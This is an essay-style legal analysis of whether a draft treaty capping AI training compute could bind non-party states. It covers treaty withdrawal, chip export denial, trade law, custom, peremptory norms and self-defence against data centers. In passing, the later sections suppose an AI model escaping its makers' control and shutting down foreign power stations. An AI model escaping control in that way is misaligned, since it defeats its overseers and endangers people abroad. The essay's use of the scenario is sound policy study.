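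A signatory can also end the duty by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to join the treaty. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000 and sent the UN such a letter in 2002. A government planning a large training run could do the same before starting the run.

A state that never joined the treaty has no obligations under it, even if every other government is a party. It still has whatever duties general international law places on all states, but none of those duties includes the treaty's 10^24 compute threshold.

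Under Article 70, the state that withdrew no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but it keeps any responsibilities that had already arisen. If it started the run during the draft's twelve-month notice period, it broke the treaty, and leaving does not erase the breach. The same applies if it kept a large chip cluster that it had to remove or disable before leaving. If it met all these duties and later built a new cluster, the training limit no longer applies to the run.

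Article 70 allows a treaty to keep binding a state that has withdrawn, and MIRI's draft does so by keeping former members subject to protective actions. Members can argue that such a state accepted this risk when it ratified, which is their best argument from consent against any non-party. But lawyers disagree about whether a government can irrevocably consent in advance to a future attack. The ban on aggression, as a peremptory norm, also limits what the state could agree to in the first place.

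### What members may refuse

Members can still put pressure on outsiders by peaceful means. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that American cuts in aid and trade with Nicaragua did not breach the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs. But it found that the general trade embargo breached a commercial treaty between the two countries. Outsiders have no general right to buy chips, but an existing agreement may give them one.

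Article I of MIRI's draft treaty reserves ownership of potentially dangerous AI chips for parties, which goes further than refusing to sell chips to outsiders. Members can withhold their own chips, factories, software and repair services from a state that never joined, but a treaty gives them no right to deprive it of chips already in its data centers. For those chips, the article only states what members want, and they would need another legal basis to achieve it.

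A threat of force could also invalidate a state's consent to join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. A state that joined only because members had unlawfully threatened to bomb it could later say that it had never validly joined. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that joins the treaty because it needs chips is therefore still bound by it.

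The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with states that had not joined. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. It also provided for bans on imports of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. But a non-party could keep trading if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the protocol's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. The restrictions therefore pressed outsiders to follow the limits more than to join the treaty.

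Every UN member had joined by 2009. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Article 4. South Korea had large export industries to protect and joined in 1992, shortly before the export ban took effect. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade measures were crucial, because staying out became more costly as more countries joined. But China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' costs, and the money probably mattered to them at least as much as the trade measures. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, so a country could join and keep its refrigerators. A government that wanted the most capable AI for its army or its economy would have no comparable substitute.

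The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel because it deals with weapons. Its parties may not transfer the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-parties. Since 2000 the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group of chemicals, which have some industrial uses. Parties may export a third group, made in large quantities for ordinary industry, to non-parties only with a certificate that the buyer will not use the chemicals for weapons.

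The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade bans against non-members influenced at least one important government, the United States. Before the Senate voted on the convention in April 1997, the American chemical industry lobbied for it and warned that staying out could cost about $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved it days before it came into force. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for over a quarter of a century, and all three cite security reasons or plainly have them. Syria stayed out until 2013, when it joined under the threat of American airstrikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. Trade pressure seems to have worked best on states with large export industries and no strong military reason to refuse.

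Inducements can help with some of the others. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could be designed to obey treaties, discusses deals in which the leading AI states share the technology's benefits with others, and warns that states may later find those promises hard to enforce. A country that stopped building its own models in return for foreign AI services would have good reason to worry about this. If it remained a non-party, members could ease the worry by making its access an irrevocable right under Article 37, though the members would lose some leverage.

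### The limits of trade law

Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so most holdouts would too. WTO rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another or to discriminate between trading partners. The third-party rule protects a holdout's market access as well as its territory, so other members cannot cancel its WTO rights by signing a compute treaty without it.

The coalition would have to rely on an exception to WTO rules, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. In a 1998 dispute over American shrimp imports, WTO judges accepted that the United States could restrict trade to protect sea turtles. They still ruled against the United States, partly because it demanded that exporting countries adopt essentially the American program and paid too little attention to their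 different conditions. A ban on selling chips to every non-party, including one that trained nothing above the limit and welcomed inspectors, would invite the same objection. An exemption for such compliant states, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would help answer it.

Another exception covers essential security interests, including supplies for armed forces and measures taken in an "emergency in international relations." In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. Treaty members would then have to defend their view of the danger from AI before a tribunal, possibly against governments that do not share it. They would have a much stronger case for restricting specialized AI chips than for restricting the processors in ordinary phones, which MIRI's draft treaty would also control.

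In practice, trade law only weakly limits export restrictions. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and it kept the controls. Since 2019 the WTO has also lacked enough judges to hear appeals, so a state that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing it. Trade law gives the coalition reasons to write narrow and fair restrictions, but it probably could not stop a determined coalition from denying chips to a holdout.

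### Could chip control make force unnecessary?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that relies only on denying states chips. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless an international agency had found that the state complied with safety rules. A state that later came into compliance could buy chips again. The proposal is modeled on the NPT, whose parties supply nuclear material and equipment only under international safeguards.

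Belfield had good reasons to think this could work. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could run the system. The restrictions could also be narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips were less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so restricting them would hurt far fewer buyers than MIRI's controls would.

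He also argued that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That is true in a race, where a developer must keep up with rivals who are buying better chips, but less true under a fixed cap. If everyone else has stopped, a holdout only needs to reach a certain number of operations, and an old H100 performs as many per second as it did when new. The chips will eventually wear out, but they may do a great deal of forbidden training first.

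A holdout would not need many chips. At full speed, 64 H100s could complete a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. They would cost about $2 million at the 2025 price used in MIRI's comparison. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so a holdout might need two or three times as many, but a government could smuggle that number or find it in a few universities. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train the model underlying R1, a run well over the proposed limit. NVIDIA had designed those chips to comply with an early version of the American export controls.

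A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s a full year at full speed, and the chips alone would cost around $1 billion. Few countries could assemble such a cluster secretly if the main suppliers refused to sell. Refusing to sell chips could therefore keep most states outside the treaty from doing very large runs without military force, but it could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP on a state that already had a modest stock of chips.

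Belfield acknowledged that denial would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into training with less compute. In September 2024 he judged that smuggling was small and domestic supply was years if not decades away. His judgment about domestic supply already needs some qualification, because Huawei and other Chinese firms make AI chips. He thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China. If a treaty meant to stop superintelligence everywhere took that form, China would remain a large chip producer outside it and could build its own clusters and sell chips to other holdouts.

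He also noted that some states would resent a system that divided the world into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it, as critics say the NPT does. He gave the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, as examples of countries that might object. Giving every state that complies access on equal terms would reduce the resentment and help the coalition under trade law.

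If the danger begins only with very large training runs, a coalition that included China could probably contain most holdouts by refusing to sell them chips. If it begins near 10^24 FLOP, cutting off sales would come too late for any state that already had a few hundred good chips. Members would then be most tempted to use force against small runs, which are hard to detect and about as large as runs that developers have already completed without disaster.

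## Can a limit on AI training come to bind every state without its consent?

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognizes that a treaty's rule can bind a non-party once it has become customary law. Customary rules can include specific numbers. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. In 2012 the International Court of Justice applied that figure in a dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia, although Colombia has never joined the convention. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on AI training could in principle become customary law too.

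The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, completed in 2018, require two elements for a rule of custom, general practice and acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the International Court of Justice explained how a treaty rule can meet this test. The rule must have a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning it could serve as a general rule for everyone. Participation in the treaty should be very widespread and representative, and should include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. State practice, including that of the specially affected states, must be extensive and virtually uniform, and states must follow the rule because they think the law requires it. The Court did not insist on a long period of practice.

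The seabed method in that case failed the test. States could opt out of it through reservations, and too few had ratified the convention. More than half of the states that had used the method were or soon became parties to the convention, so the Court presumed that they were simply applying it.

If 150 states joined a compute treaty and kept their training runs small, this would show that they keep their promises to each other, but not that they think every state has a duty to limit training. Better evidence would have to come from states outside the treaty, and a successful treaty would leave few of them. The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out this paradox about treaties in general in 1970.

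Small training runs in other countries would be little evidence that customary law limits training. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that international law must forbid states from prosecuting foreign sailors over collisions on the high seas, because states rarely did so. The Permanent Court of International Justice replied that abstaining would matter only if states abstained because they felt a duty to. A country without large data centers stays under 10^24 FLOP whether or not it feels such a duty, because it has no means of exceeding that limit.

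A customary limit on AI training would specially affect any holdout with a large stock of chips, so that state's refusal would count heavily. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in 1996. Most states wanted to ban their use, but the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence, and the Court found no customary rule that specifically prohibited using the weapons.

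Customary international law can form quickly if states want it to. By 1985 the International Court of Justice accepted that coastal states had rights over resources up to 200 miles from shore, nine years before the convention containing that rule came into force. But coastal states gained fish and oil from that rule, whereas a compute limit would require the most capable states to give something up. State practice so far is also evidence against a customary limit, because governments have allowed developers to train dozens of models above MIRI's proposed limit, and other governments do not seem to have protested that this was unlawful.

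MIRI's threshold is also poorly suited to customary international law because the head of the treaty's technical body could change it for thirty days at a time, and custom develops too slowly to follow such changes. Customary law could more plausibly include a general rule, such as that no state may let anyone build a superintelligence without agreed safeguards. But that rule would not settle whether a particular training run breaks it, which the numerical limit was supposed to do.

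### The persistent objector

Even if a limit on AI training became customary international law, a state that kept objecting could probably avoid being bound by it. Conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission's 2018 text exempts a state that objected while the rule was forming, for as long as it keeps objecting. The state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently.

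When negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. A government that wanted to keep training large models could publish a similar statement on the day others signed a compute treaty.

The exemption is less useful to states that don't anticipate the rule. A country with no AI industry might not bother to object, and then be bound ten years later when it can afford a data center. New states get no chance to object to older rules. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, uses these cases to argue that custom is a nonconsensual form of law. He says a state may stay silent for political reasons or because the rule hardly affects it, so silence isn't consent. This seems right, but it offers little help to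 a compute coalition that wants to bind every state. The countries most likely to race would have objected from the start and be exempt, so custom would mainly bind countries that had paid no attention.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

With or without a compute treaty, customary law requires a holdout state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm in other states.

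The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to send the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also limited the smelter's future emissions. The International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

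The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the fullest modern statement of the duty to prevent significant harm in its advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The Court held that the duty begins as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, before any damage occurs. The size of the risk depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. States must then act with due diligence, which includes regulating and monitoring private companies as well as public bodies, assessing the risks of planned activities, and sometimes notifying and consulting other states. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, and a state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" fails to meet this standard.

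People who worry about superintelligence could use much of the law on transboundary harm. Even a small chance of losing control of an AI system could count as a serious risk if the result might be human extinction. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm explicitly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm.

The Court also said that customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. If a non-party cooperates with the treaty members as a member would, this may "in certain instances" show that it is meeting its customary obligations. If it does not, it "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to those obligations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called the equal application of custom a key point because the United States was withdrawing from the Paris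 Agreement.

The Court described treaty and custom as independent sources of obligation that inform each other without necessarily overlapping. It did not say that states outside the treaties owe the obligations in them, such as the Paris Agreement's duty to submit a national climate plan every five years. It also said that states need not conclude treaties, although they must try in good faith to find some form of collective action. Under this approach, a government might be at fault for refusing even to discuss the dangers of AI, but it would not be at fault for declining to sign a treaty after discussing them.

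### From emissions to training runs

The opinion concerns the environment, and it is uncertain how far its reasoning applies to AI. The principle in *Corfu Channel* is broad enough to cover a dangerous data center. But the Commission's articles on prevention deal with harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, which fits a leaking chemical plant better than a model that causes harm after escaping human control.

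The evidence of harm is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The Court could rely on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and it held that the standard of care is more demanding where generally recognized science shows that significant harm is highly probable. Scientists have reached no comparable agreement about superintelligence. The General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI in 2025. If the panel found that certain kinds of training are dangerous, its finding would considerably strengthen the legal case against a state that refuses to join, and would do so more than another hundred ratifications by states with few chips.

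Even with such evidence, the duty is to take care, which a state can do without obeying a cap. Brazil, for example, could stay outside the treaty and license a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. If it had outside experts test the model during training, told other governments about the run, and had the legal power to stop it, Brazil might well satisfy its duty. A government that secretly conducted a much smaller run without assessing the risks might breach that duty.

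The treaty's limit could still matter as evidence. In judging due diligence, the Court takes into account current standards, including those in treaties and non-binding instruments. If nearly every state accepted a limit of 10^24 FLOP, judges could treat it as a benchmark and expect a state that exceeded it to explain why its training run was safe. This would help a coalition, because a holdout could no longer answer every question by saying that it never signed. But a duty to explain is much weaker than a duty to stay within the limit, and the Court's opinion is advisory and concerned treaties that nearly all states had joined.

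### Treaties that claim to hold for everyone

Some treaties create arrangements that even states outside them must recognize. In September 1948 members of a Zionist militant group killed Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation even from a non-member, as Israel then was. In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) the Court answered yes, reasoning that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create an organization with "objective international personality", which meant that non-members also had to recognize it as a legal person.

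By the same reasoning, a compute treaty with very wide membership could create an agency that non-parties would have to recognize as a legal entity. If a non-party's agents murdered one of the agency's inspectors abroad, the agency could bring a claim against that state. But the Court did not say that the UN's founders could impose the Charter's obligations on Israel. An organization can have the legal capacity to bring a claim against a state without having any power to make rules for it.

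The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 looks like a closer precedent because it is meant to govern everyone's conduct in Antarctica. Twelve states agreed to keep the continent free of military activity and nuclear explosions. Under Article X, each party must make "appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter of the United Nations," so that nobody acts there against the treaty's principles or purposes. MIRI's draft is similar in that it creates a duty to assist, or at least not impede, measures against non-parties.

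But Article X binds the parties and requires their efforts to comply with the UN Charter, so it gives them no new right to use force. Antarctica is also unusual because no state has generally recognized sovereignty over any of it. The parties can pressure an unwelcome expedition there without attacking anyone's homeland, whereas a holdout's data center would normally be on its own territory. Even so, Malaysia campaigned against the Antarctic arrangement at the UN from the 1980s as the rule of a self-selected club, and joined the treaty only in 2011.

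Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the International Law Commission's drafts on treaties in the 1960s, proposed an article on treaties that create regimes valid for everyone. The Commission left the article out because it doubted that states would accept it. It thought that outsiders' consent and the growth of custom could explain such regimes well enough. A compute coalition that called its treaty a universal regime would therefore still have to show that outsiders had consented or that the limit had become custom.

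### Could a ban on superintelligence become a peremptory norm?

A peremptory norm binds even a state that has persistently objected to it, so only such a norm could bind a major power determined to refuse a limit on AI training. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a norm becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognizes it as one, and only a later norm of the same rank can change it.

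The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) set out a two-part test for a peremptory norm. The rule must first be one of general international law, usually custom. States must then also accept that no exception to it is permissible. This requires acceptance by a "very large and representative majority of States", but not by every state. The views of scientists or campaigners may help to explain what states think, but they cannot replace acceptance by states. In an annex, the Commission gave a non-exhaustive list of eight norms that it had previously described as peremptory: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right to self-determination.

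One or two governments could not block a new norm. But a ban on superintelligence would fail the test today, because there is no general rule against superintelligence for states to elevate. If the United States or China rejected a ban and states in several regions supported it, the majority in favor of the ban would hardly be representative, even if it included many small states. If nearly every state accepted the ban and a single government refused, the argument for binding that government would be much stronger, though most of the accepting states would presumably have joined the treaty too.

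States might agree on an abstract rule well before they agreed on a practical one. Few governments would defend a right to build a machine they expected to kill everyone, but governments disagree about whether and when present methods will lead to one. A peremptory ban on knowingly building such a machine would not cover a government that sincerely believed its model was safe. A ban on every training run above 10^24 FLOP would, but it would have far less support. Existing peremptory norms mostly forbid acts that are terrible in themselves, whereas a compute limit is a precaution that would forbid many harmless runs.

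Some lawyers want to rely less on what states have accepted. Haque (2022) criticizes the Commission for centering its account on the idea that these norms allow no exceptions. He argues that their moral function better explains their content and effects. An advocate of a compute treaty might say that protecting humanity from extinction serves such a function better than almost any rule on the Commission's list. That would be a good moral argument for adopting the norm, but under Article 53 states would still have to accept it.

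In *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, Ramcharan, a former senior UN human rights official, argues that the Commission's conclusions have little to do with the threats the planet faces, and calls for "instant *jus cogens*". Applied to AI, this could mean that a ban binds every state as soon as the danger is clear enough. But someone would have to declare the norm, and it is hard to settle who. If the coalition could do so over the objections of other governments, a rival group could equally declare that every people has an inalienable right to advanced AI. Requiring states as a whole to accept the norm prevents this, though it makes the law slow to respond in an emergency.

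### Why a universal duty would not authorize a strike

If states did accept a ban on superintelligence that bound everyone, it would probably be an obligation owed to all states, so any state could complain of a breach. The International Court of Justice introduced this idea in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). The Court rejected Belgium's claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, because the right to complain belonged to Canada. But it distinguished obligations owed to a particular state from those owed to the international community as a whole, such as the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

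The duty to prevent harm may already belong in this category. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the Court's 2025 opinion treated states' climate duties as owed to all. If duties concerning dangerous AI were also owed to all, even a country that had never built a data center could object to a reckless training run on another continent.

Treaty members with a legal complaint against a holdout could still easily find that no court can decide it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2006 it held that the peremptory status of the ban on genocide did not remove this requirement. Guzman notes that only a minority of UN members accept the court's jurisdiction in general, and that Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does.

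The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out how states may respond to a breach. The International Law Commission wrote them, and courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. Under Article 48, any state may demand that another stop breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole and make reparation to the victims. Article 41 requires all states to cooperate to end a serious breach of a peremptory norm, but only "through lawful means". It also forbids them to recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

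A state injured by the breach may take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement with the offender. It must normally first ask the offender to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate. For states that are not themselves injured, Article 54 preserves only the right to take "lawful measures". The International Law Commission left open whether these include countermeasures, because it found state practice sparse and the law uncertain. Some governments have since frozen assets and suspended agreements over breaches that did not directly injure them, so the case for allowing such steps is stronger than it was in 2001. Even if uninjured states may take countermeasures, Article 50 prohibits any countermeasure that involves force, including airstrikes.

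In the *Corfu Channel* case, British ships hit mines in Albanian waters, and three weeks later Britain sent in minesweepers without permission, saying it needed to secure the mines as evidence before they disappeared. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but it also held that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty. It rejected such a right of intervention because powerful states would be the ones to use it and could easily abuse it. Members of a compute treaty who raided a holdout's data center to copy its training records would be relying on much the same argument that the Court rejected.

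The Court has taken a similar approach to genocide, which matters because a coalition might answer that mines in a strait are a small matter compared with human extinction. In 2007 it held that every party to the Genocide Convention must do what it reasonably can to prevent genocide, even abroad, but that a state may act only within the limits of international law. In March 2022, after Russia claimed to be stopping a genocide in eastern Ukraine, the Court doubted that the convention authorized one state to use force on another's territory for that purpose. That remark came in an order on interim measures, and in 2024 the Court found that it had no jurisdiction to rule on Russia's use of force under the convention. Still, both statements suggest that a duty to prevent a catastrophe does not give a state permission to invade another.

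Making the limit on AI training a peremptory norm, the highest rank of international law, would not help members justify force either. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, so a clause that conflicted with it could void the whole treaty, and only a new peremptory norm could change the ban. Members would therefore have to show that states as a whole now accepted attacks on dangerous data centers, which is a much larger claim than that they had accepted a limit on training.

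The ban on aggression may not cover every use of force. The General Assembly's 1974 definition lists the bombardment of another state's territory as aggression, but allows the Security Council to conclude that an incident was not grave enough to qualify. A cyberattack that disabled a few servers might not be grave enough, so a clause allowing it might not void the treaty. The attack could still violate Article 2(4) of the Charter or the holdout state's sovereignty. A strike would still need to fall under one of the Charter's two exceptions, self-defence or Security Council authorization, and a plea of necessity would also be difficult to rely on.

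### The case against requiring consent

The difficulty of binding a holdout may mean that international law gives consent too much weight. Several lawyers have argued this since the early 1990s, usually about environmental problems.

The German lawyer Christian Tomuschat argued in lectures published in 1993 that a framework of basic rules binds states whether or not they agree to it. The same year, Jonathan Charney, an American law professor, argued that international law can create uniform rules for every state when a global threat requires them. He gave an important role to multilateral forums, where governments can debate a rule openly and show that they support it as general law. He also doubted that a persistent objector could hold out against such a rule for long. If they are right, sovereignty alone does not entitle a state to veto rules that everyone else needs.

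Guzman makes the economic version of this argument. A new rule that needs every state's consent can pass only if it leaves every state better off or the winners pay the losers. A rule that greatly benefited 190 states could fail because it left one slightly worse off. Holdouts can also use their position to demand a lot in return for joining. He thinks the NPT's holdouts show how payment and pressure can fail.

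He considers a "doomsday" clause, under which nobody is bound unless everyone joins. A free rider would then have to choose between joining and having no treaty. But a state that preferred no treaty could block it by refusing to join, so the clause would suit a compute treaty poorly if even one capable government hoped to win the AI race.

Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, asks when rules made without consent work, using examples from terrorism, the environment and human rights. In some cases, each state does best by following a rule once it is in place, so imposing the rule can improve both participation and compliance. In other cases, states still have as strong an incentive to defect as before.

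AI could fall on either side of this line, depending on what governments believe. If they all thought that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, each would want to avoid building one, whatever the others did. A universal rule would mainly reassure them and set the point at which to stop. If some thought that the first country to build one would dominate the world, the rule would increase what they could gain by breaking it. A coalition would be most tempted to impose a limit on these governments, but by Helfer's reasoning an imposed rule would do least to change their behavior.

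Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined whether states were turning away from consent on antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing. He found that formal international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal and unilateral measures, often dominated by powerful states. Such measures can be effective, as they were in terrorism financing. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about thirty members that began with money laundering, listed 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative in 2000 and 2001 and warned banks against them. Most had never joined the task force, but by October 2006 all 23 had done enough to be taken off the list. A few chip-producing countries could put similar pressure on a holdout without claiming that their rules were universal law.

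Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, worry that such arrangements favor a few powerful states. This is a serious problem for a compute treaty, since the countries that make the chips and train the leading models would write the rules, and they might gain commercially from keeping others behind. Requiring consent wouldn't remove the inequality, but it would give weaker states something to bargain with. It would also protect them if the experts are wrong. If a group of states could impose a limit on everyone and it turned out to be unnecessary, the countries it harmed would have trouble getting it lifted.

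Guzman accepts much of this. He wants states to remain the main political units, and he proposes that international organizations issue stronger recommendations and that governments put more pressure on states that ignore them. He expects this to make it harder for a few states to resist beneficial policies that impose "small costs" on their people. Giving up advanced AI might be a large burden, and losing a data center to an airstrike certainly would be.

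These arguments do not extend to military force. Guzman's proposal relies on soft law, meaning rules that influence states without formally binding them. Helfer focuses on rules that states will follow because it suits them, and Krisch mainly describes how governments already behave. Tomuschat and Charney make the strongest case that a state could owe a duty it never accepted, but a state that breaches such a duty keeps its legal protection from attack, as Albania did in 1949.

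## Could treaty members strike a non-party in self-defence?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves each state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council takes the measures needed to maintain peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately. Customary law also requires defensive force to be necessary and proportionate.

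MIRI's draft treaty invokes the right of self-defence to justify pre-emptive strikes, on the ground that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party. But Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, not just a threat. The Charter leaves threats to peace mainly to the Security Council.

Treaty members cannot waive a non-party's protection from force, so their self-defence argument must be valid without relying on the treaty. If it is, any state could use it. A frightened government could already use it to justify striking American or Chinese data centers, because developers in both countries have trained models above the draft treaty's limit.

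### What counts as an armed attack

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua and mined Nicaraguan harbours. It said it was defending El Salvador, because Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels there. The International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, though it may break other rules. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

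Training a model is much further from an armed attack than arming rebels is, because training harms nobody abroad while it is going on. In the Nicaragua case, the United States also argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. The Court replied that no rule limits a state's armaments except the rules that state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If a state may lawfully buy tanks that alarm its neighbours, it is hard to see how buying chips could be an armed attack.

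The Court also held that a state that suffers an armed attack must declare this and ask for help before others may defend it. MIRI's draft avoids this requirement by treating every party as a potential victim, so each can claim to be defending itself.

In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the Court put the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence. American forces had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The Court found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible. A treaty member that bombed a non-party's data center would have the same burden of proof, and it could not meet that burden by relying on the draft's presumption that any unauthorized run above the limit aims at superintelligence.

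### How early may a state strike?

On the strictest reading of Article 51, a state may use force only once an armed attack has begun. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie defended this view in 1963, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has repeatedly opposed any looser interpretation. Some who hold this view accept that an attack begins when missiles are launched rather than when they land, but even this version rules out any strike on a training run.

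Others allow force against an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle the next year and argued that the raid satisfied it.

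The *Caroline* is an imperfect precedent, since the rebels were already fighting and war was still lawful in 1837. But the view that states may defend themselves against imminent attacks has wide support. The United States and Britain accept it, and in 2005 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats. The International Court of Justice left the question open in *Nicaragua* because neither side had raised it. Taken literally, Webster's test could hardly cover a training run that will last for months.

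The most permissive reading allows a state to use force at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is not close in time. The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction give little warning. It claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack." Many governments rejected this. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament in 2004 that the law does not allow pre-emptive strikes against threats more remote than an imminent attack.

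Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful version in 2012. He suggested judging imminence by several factors, including how immediate and probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it with less damage to others. The British and Australian attorneys general endorsed these factors in 2017. But Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, and he required a reasonable and objective basis for expecting an armed attack.

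Grimal and Pollard (2022) go further and defend some pre-emptive force against threats that are not imminent. They think AI systems could help a state judge when force is the last resort and plan better to protect civilians. But they too have in mind a threatened use of force. These readings differ on how early a state may respond to an attack, but all of them require an actual or threatened attack.

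### A catastrophe nobody intends

A holdout that starts a large training run probably wants economic growth, scientific prestige or military power. It has no plan to attack anyone, and treaty members fear an accident. Lawyers have written more about using AI as a weapon than about attacking AI projects, though the second topic is beginning to attract attention. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026) considers how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI.

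In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) considers accidents in which an AI system that a state deploys against or within another state does something the deploying state did not intend, such as a drone mistaking a civilian for a terrorist. He reports that most specialists think Article 2(4) forbids only intentional force. Those who have examined what the state must intend generally require an intention to use force against the particular state that suffers it. On that view, a holdout whose model escaped and shut down power stations abroad would not have used force.

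Buchan disagrees, and thinks a state can breach the prohibition of force without intention or negligence. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States blamed on outdated maps. China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the prohibition, and some lawyers infer that an accidental attack does not breach it. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. He also cites recent statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand, for example, consider the effects a state "intended or reasonably expected".

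The cyber statements seem to be better evidence than China's complaint, which could have referred to the law protecting embassies. China did mention that law, and Buchan concedes that no government specifically cited the prohibition of force. But the cyber statements concern operations that a state launches against others, and training a model domestically is different, even if its creators later lose control of it.

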